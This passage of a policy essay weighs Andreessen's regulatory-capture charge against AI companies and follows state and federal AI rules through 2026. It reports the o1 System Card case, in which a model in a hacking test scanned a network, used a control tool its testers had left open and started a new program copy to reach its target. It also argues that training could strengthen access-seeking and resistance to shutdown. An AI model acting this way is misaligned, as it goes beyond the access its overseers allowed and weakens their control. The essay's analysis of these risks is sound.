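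Andreessen has a good reply to these criticisms, which is that everyone knows what a venture capitalist does. He published the essay on his firm's own website, whereas Yandle's original Bootleggers kept out of sight. His declared interest also doesn't refute his argument. Licensing could shut out start-ups even if the person who points this out owns shares in them, and people with money at stake are often the first to notice a rule's drawbacks. But Altman's interest in OpenAI's success was no secret either, and neither is a safety researcher's employer, so their arguments deserve a hearing as much as Andreessen's does.

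### Whether AI can have goals

Andreessen's claim that AI has no goals because it isn't alive drew some of the sharpest replies. Janz joked that the sentence could win a prize for how many questionable assumptions it contained. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a contributor to *Eliciting responses to Marc Andreessen's Why AI Will Save the World* called it a trap to conclude that AI poses no existential risk just because it has no intentions.

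Safety writers usually use "goal" in a modest sense that doesn't require a system to be alive or to have evolved. A chess program feels nothing, but it works towards checkmate by estimating how likely each available move is to lead to a win and playing the best one, even if that means sacrificing its queen. More generally, such a system chooses the action *a* that maximises E[score | *a*], its expected score if it takes that action.

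Language models acquire something similar less directly. Developers first train a model to predict the next word in a huge amount of text, then usually train it further by rewarding good answers and completed tasks. Suppose an AI agent, a model that can act on a computer, completes 60% of its tasks with the access its developers gave it and 80% when it finds a way to get more. Rewarding completed tasks will then strengthen the habit of getting more access, though nobody asked for it. Money, computing power and not being switched off are also useful for many tasks. Training could therefore produce behaviour much like the drive to survive and compete that Andreessen thought only evolution could produce.

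Harm doesn't require a goal. Safety writers have pointed to Chernobyl, where the people who built the reactor didn't want a meltdown. Andreessen argued that AI is safe because it has no wishes and people own and operate it, which was also true of the reactor.

Jacobs pointed out an inconsistency in the essay. Andreessen promised "infinitely compassionate" AI tutors early on, but a few pages later he described AI as only code that doesn't want anything. He could reasonably answer that "compassionate" describes how the tutor will treat a child, without implying that it has feelings. But then a safety writer can use "goal" in the same way, to describe what a system reliably works towards.

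Andreessen could give a better answer, which is that a reward used in training doesn't automatically become a goal of the trained model. A model that has learned from human writing may have picked up ordinary human restraint from it, and may pursue a task for an hour without having any lasting aims. If this is true of future systems, it would remove much of the danger. But researchers would have to test those systems to find out, since knowing that they aren't alive doesn't settle the question.

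Andreessen has continued to describe AI as code, most recently in *AI and Accelerationism with Marc Andreessen* (2025), where he and James Ellis discussed why it is "best understood" that way. By April 2026 he had also made a different argument. According to a16z's summary, he held that utopians and doomers both expect change to come too fast, given the messy reality of eight billion people. This claim about speed could be true even if AI systems do pursue goals.

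The behaviour of AI models in tests makes the flat denial harder to defend. The *o1 System Card* (2024), OpenAI's report on the safety testing of its o1 model, describes one case. The model was asked to break into another program and retrieve a hidden piece of text, but the program failed to start. The model scanned the network, found a control tool that the testers had left open by mistake, and used it to start a new copy of the program with a command that revealed the text. Hacking is less surprising in a hacking test, and the episode is far from an attempt to kill anyone. Still, being made of code did not prevent the model from finding a route its testers had not planned when the intended one was closed. Andreessen complained in 2023 that the believers could not name early, observable warning signs, and this incident is the kind of sign he meant.

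## How the charge spread and whether the companies acted as it predicts

If the leading AI companies wanted rules that would shut out competitors, they would be expected to support such rules once legislators began writing them. From 2024, California, New York and the federal government gave them several chances to do so.

### 2024: Little Tech and SB 1047

Yandle applied his theory to AI in 2024, in Reason's *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism*, and thought Altman could be both a Baptist and a Bootlegger. Altman's call for licences "may well be altruistic", he wrote, but it could also benefit his company, because the first company to enter a sheltered market can help choose the standards for everyone else. He thought Microsoft and Google then joined in because they liked the idea of a cosy cartel.

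Yandle worried most about a permanent process in which AI companies, officials and interest groups keep adjusting the rules together. In a regulatory "sandbox", where companies try out products under supervision, each company could learn what its competitors were developing "as government referees look on". Unlike Andreessen, Yandle distinguished this process from fixed rules, which he thought had faults but would at least leave companies free to compete within them.

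In *The Little Tech Agenda* (July 2024), Andreessen and Horowitz turned the charge into a political programme for start-ups, which they call "Little Tech". They argued that successful start-ups grow into incumbents, which "pull the rope ladder up behind them" by seeking regulatory capture. They promised to support or oppose politicians on this issue alone, regardless of party. This version of the argument covers every industry and doesn't depend on anyone's fear of AI.

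The same month, the two men explained on a podcast why they were backing Donald Trump for president. According to the extracts in Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* (2026), Horowitz complained that the Biden White House expected only a few companies to be able to build large models. He wanted to regulate problems once they appeared, and compared acting earlier to outlawing cars because somebody might one day build an uncontrollable one that went 500 miles an hour.

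By then California's legislature was considering SB 1047, a bill covering AI models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and more than $100 million to train, along with costly modifications of those models. Developers would have had to write and follow safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. The state could have sued them after a disaster, but they would not have needed a licence.

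OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047. OpenAI warned that the bill would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state, and argued that the federal government should set the rules for frontier models. Anthropic asked for amendments and got many of them. It then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but said it wasn't certain of this. Elon Musk, who owned the rival developer xAI, supported the bill.

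a16z fought it too, which put the firm on the same side as three of the incumbents it was warning about. This doesn't prove that those companies would never want a protective rule. SB 1047 spared small developers and burdened large ones, so a Bootlegger had little reason to like it. But it was the most prominent AI safety bill in the country, and it was plainly not the cartel that Andreessen had said such efforts lead to. Newsom vetoed it in September, partly because it ignored smaller models that might be just as dangerous. The exemption that protected start-ups had become an argument against the bill.

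The companies' opposition would not have surprised most of the AI policy experts whom Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* in January and February 2024. They held 17 interviews with experts in government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States, and did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. They defined regulatory capture as industry influence that produces a policy against the public interest, which includes weakening a good rule as well as using a bad one to block newcomers.

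Most of the experts feared that companies would obtain weak rules or none at all. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of them were doubtful. One thought AI developers weren't yet seeking protection from competitors because they hadn't managed to commercialise their products. The other thought regulatory barriers to entry hardly matter when a training run costs a billion dollars. Experts mentioned agenda-setting, such as warning officials that regulation would mean losing an arms race with China, in 15 of the interviews, and lobbying and similar advocacy in 13. Most did not think that industry had already captured American AI policy.

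Seventeen interviews can't show how common these opinions are, and outsiders can only infer what companies want. The doubt based on revenue is also weaker now that leading AI companies earn tens of billions of dollars a year. But the study describes a kind of capture that Andreessen left out, and it lists his 2023 essay among accusations of capture that seem to benefit the accuser.

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues identified 249 instances of what they considered mechanisms of capture. One of the most common justifications they found was that regulation stifles innovation. By that standard, much of Andreessen's own case is a justification for capture. But the count depends heavily on their definition of capture, because a company can argue sincerely, and sometimes correctly, that a rule will stifle innovation.

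### 2025: OpenAI and Anthropic move apart

In May 2023, Altman proposed to the Senate that an agency license the most capable AI models. But in March 2025, OpenAI asked the White House to shield AI companies from state laws, and in May Altman told the Senate that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous" for America's lead in AI.

The reversal was less complete than the two testimonies suggest. *Reverse Regulatory Capture* recounts that OpenAI lobbied the European Union not to classify GPT as "high risk". That classification would have brought strict legal duties. The lobbying took place in 2022, before Altman asked the Senate for licences. He may have sincerely wanted rules for future, more dangerous systems while resisting rules for the product he was selling. He may also have found it easy to request a law that Congress was unlikely to pass.

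Neither explanation fits a plan to build a cartel. OpenAI had more reason to fear newcomers in 2025 than in 2023, because the Chinese company DeepSeek had just released a cheap, capable model that anyone could download. A Bootlegger should therefore have wanted licences more than before. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which argues against a central AI regulator, concedes that technology companies have been "remarkably unlikely to lobby for regulatory moats" in recent decades. It predicts pressure from other groups whose livelihoods AI threatens, including those in law, health care and universities. If these groups demanded rules against AI in their own fields, they would fit the Bootlegger's role better than OpenAI does.

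In August 2025, opponents of strict state rules launched Leading the Future with more than $100 million. It is a super PAC, a political fund that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Its backers included a16z, the investor Joe Lonsdale and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave his own money, not the company's. a16z had accused leading AI companies of wanting regulation, and it was now funding a campaign against regulation alongside the president of one of them. Brockman had also co-signed the 2023 proposal for an international agency to inspect the most powerful AI projects. He could consistently support a single global inspector and oppose a patchwork of state laws, but one of the fund's first targets was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's AI safety bill.

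Anthropic, by contrast, endorsed California's SB 53 in September. The bill was a milder successor to SB 1047, and Newsom signed it that month. The law requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. It also requires developers to report serious safety incidents and protects employees who raise concerns. OpenAI did not endorse the bill, and asked California to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead.

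In October, David Sacks, a venture capitalist and then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was responding to an essay by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark about his fear of what AI might become. Andreessen's Baptists and Bootleggers were mostly different people, but Sacks cast one company as both. This made the charge harder to test, because any warning from Anthropic could now count as evidence of the strategy.

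Amodei replied that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, and that Anthropic had supported SB 53's exemption for companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. Anthropic gains from start-ups that build products on its models, but those that train their own frontier models are competitors. The exemption is a better answer because it covers both groups.

A former congressional staffer interviewed by Wei and colleagues had already offered a more careful version of Sacks's charge, suggesting that large companies may want to turn their existing practices into law so that they spend nothing extra while competitors have to catch up. Anthropic had published a safety framework two years before SB 53 required one. But so had OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and the law didn't require one from small start-ups, so Anthropic stood to gain only a modest advantage over large rivals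 with weaker practices.

In December, New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, which resembles SB 53 and takes effect in January 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic both said they supported it, but asked for a federal law. The same month, Trump issued an executive order that, according to the law firm DWT (2025), aimed to preempt or penalise burdensome state AI rules. DWT expected the states to challenge any concrete steps. Two months later, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI regulation.

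### 2026: Licensing in practice

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had formidable hacking abilities, and the White House drafted an order under which developers would voluntarily show the government their most capable models before release. The administration cancelled the signing ceremony hours beforehand, reportedly after calls from Sacks and other technology leaders, according to the law and national security publication Lawfare. One fear was that voluntary review would become licensing. On 2 June Trump signed a revised order that cut the review period from 90 days to 30. NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* highlights a clause saying the order does not authorise "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting".

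Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Mythos and Fable 5, a model it had released that week. According to Axios' *AI+* (2026), an urgent report from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, prompted the decision. The government was concerned about a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic objected that the same standard would stop every leading developer from releasing new models. But in the statement quoted in Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026), it still said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in statute. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein noted that Amodei had argued for such a power in an essay that month, with protection against political favouritism.

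Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after Anthropic had addressed the jailbreak, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76*. Meanwhile, the government had asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. OpenAI released it on 26 June to a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to officials. Altman publicly called this "bad news" and had told his staff it was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The administration approved a broad launch in early July.

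In the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner called the result a licensing system in all but name, and he did so again in Lawfare. When Conner (2026) returned to the subject in October in *The Many Open Questions*, the administration still had not published its framework, so the public could not tell which models the framework covered.

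This arrangement resembles what Altman had asked for in 2023, but he no longer wanted it, and it held back his own company and Anthropic first. A case-by-case system can still favour insiders. Altman discussed GPT-5.6 with the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, just before its release, which few start-up founders could have done. Conner warned that a president could restrict one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which his family had invested. This danger is closer to the constant private dealing between companies and officials that Yandle feared than to Andreessen's cartel.

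Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, free-market advocates who usually oppose Anthropic, defended it, arguing that even people who dislike its regulatory strategy should object to the government's escalation, according to R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation* (2026). Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, said in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) that he supported clear regulation, but that "it's hard to build when there's a moving target". A company may therefore ask for a law because it wants predictable rules, without hoping to exclude competitors.

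Andreessen's own comment was ambiguous. On 13 June, BlockBeats' *a16z Co-founder* reported that he strongly opposed regulation if it meant layers of approval that entrench large companies, and supported it if it meant guardrails that build trust. Coinlive described the same post as satire. The pattern closely resembles a famous 1952 speech by Noah Sweat, a Mississippi legislator, who declared himself firmly against whiskey if that meant the devil's brew and firmly for it if that meant good cheer. The speech would be a fitting model, since it was about Prohibition, Andreessen's favourite comparison. Whether or not the post was satire, he repeated the Bootlegger argument without taking a position on what the government had just done to Anthropic.

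Sacks, who had by then left the White House, revived the charge of regulatory capture in August on a podcast he co-hosts, where another investor, Gavin Baker, also criticised Anthropic. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Amodei told Baker that Anthropic tries hard to design proposals that slow frontier companies and help smaller competitors, often by exempting companies below some level of revenue or training costs. Sacks then predicted that any AI agency would create long queues for testing and hold America back against China. Those queues would also delay Anthropic's models, so Anthropic would benefit only if its rivals had to wait longer.

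Lonsdale similarly warned in September that the safety rules Anthropic and OpenAI were promoting could create an oligopoly, according to Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* (2026). He would profit from such an oligopoly as an investor in Anthropic, which makes his warning more credible than if he had invested only in Anthropic's competitors. But his interests were mixed, because he also invests in other technology companies and had backed Leading the Future.

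In his August article for the Center for American Progress, Conner urged Congress to write its own rules for frontier models. These might let the president restrict a model temporarily, but they would also require disclosure, give companies access to the courts and perhaps allow Congress to overrule the president's decision. He saw two recently introduced bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to address some of these problems. Amodei's June essay supports a power to block releases in principle, though Anthropic's first response to SB 1047 shows that the company can share a bill's aim and still demand major changes.

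### Yandle's clues and the new rules

Yandle advised looking for Bootleggers in the details of a rule. The table applies his clues to the two state laws and the federal arrangement.

| Yandle's clue | SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Federal arrangement of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prescribes a particular technology | No. Developers write their own safety frameworks | Unknown while the framework is secret |
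| Treats newcomers more strictly | No. The heaviest duties fall on developers with over $500 million in revenue | Not so far. The known restrictions hit leading developers |
| Exempts companies already in the market | No | No. Anthropic had to withdraw a model already on sale |
| Sets reviews that only newcomers must pass | No | No, but officials can treat each company differently |

The state laws therefore look less like a Bootlegger's work than almost any of Yandle's examples do. A new company can train a frontier model and avoid the heaviest duties until its business is large. Under SB 53, smaller frontier developers have only light duties, such as reporting serious incidents.

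The exemption helps a start-up most while it is small. If compliance cost $5 million a year, that would be 1% of revenue for a company that had just crossed the $500 million line, but less than 0.01% for Anthropic, whose revenue was running at $65 billion a year in August 2026, according to a Bloomberg story that Kahn cited. The relative burden is heaviest for the mid-sized challenger, which may be the company most likely to threaten the leaders. But $5 million is small compared with the cost of training a frontier model, so the cost of chips and electricity will probably keep out far more competitors than these laws do.

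Thresholds can also fall. SB 53 requires a state agency to recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, and a future legislature could extend the duties to smaller companies after an accident. Even without such a change, smaller companies could face costs through contracts, because a bank or hospital that gets a safety framework from Anthropic may start to expect one from every supplier. Differences between state laws would add to the legal work. a16z's *The Precautionary Empire* argues that large companies have the lawyers, lobbyists and compliance teams to handle such demands, and that start-ups don't.

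Kahn accepted that large companies find compliance easier, but pointed out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules. The comparison favours Kahn's argument, since opening a restaurant doesn't take a billion dollars. But it does show that a rule can give large companies a slight advantage and still leave plenty of competition, and that the public may accept that advantage in return for the protection.

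Another California proposal, SB 813, gave a16z better grounds for concern. It would have given AI developers some protection from lawsuits if they met the standards of an approved private body. Matt Perault, a16z's head of AI policy, said qualifying might cost so much that only the biggest companies could take part, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *a16z on Protecting Little Tech*. Small developers would then lack the legal protection their larger competitors had.
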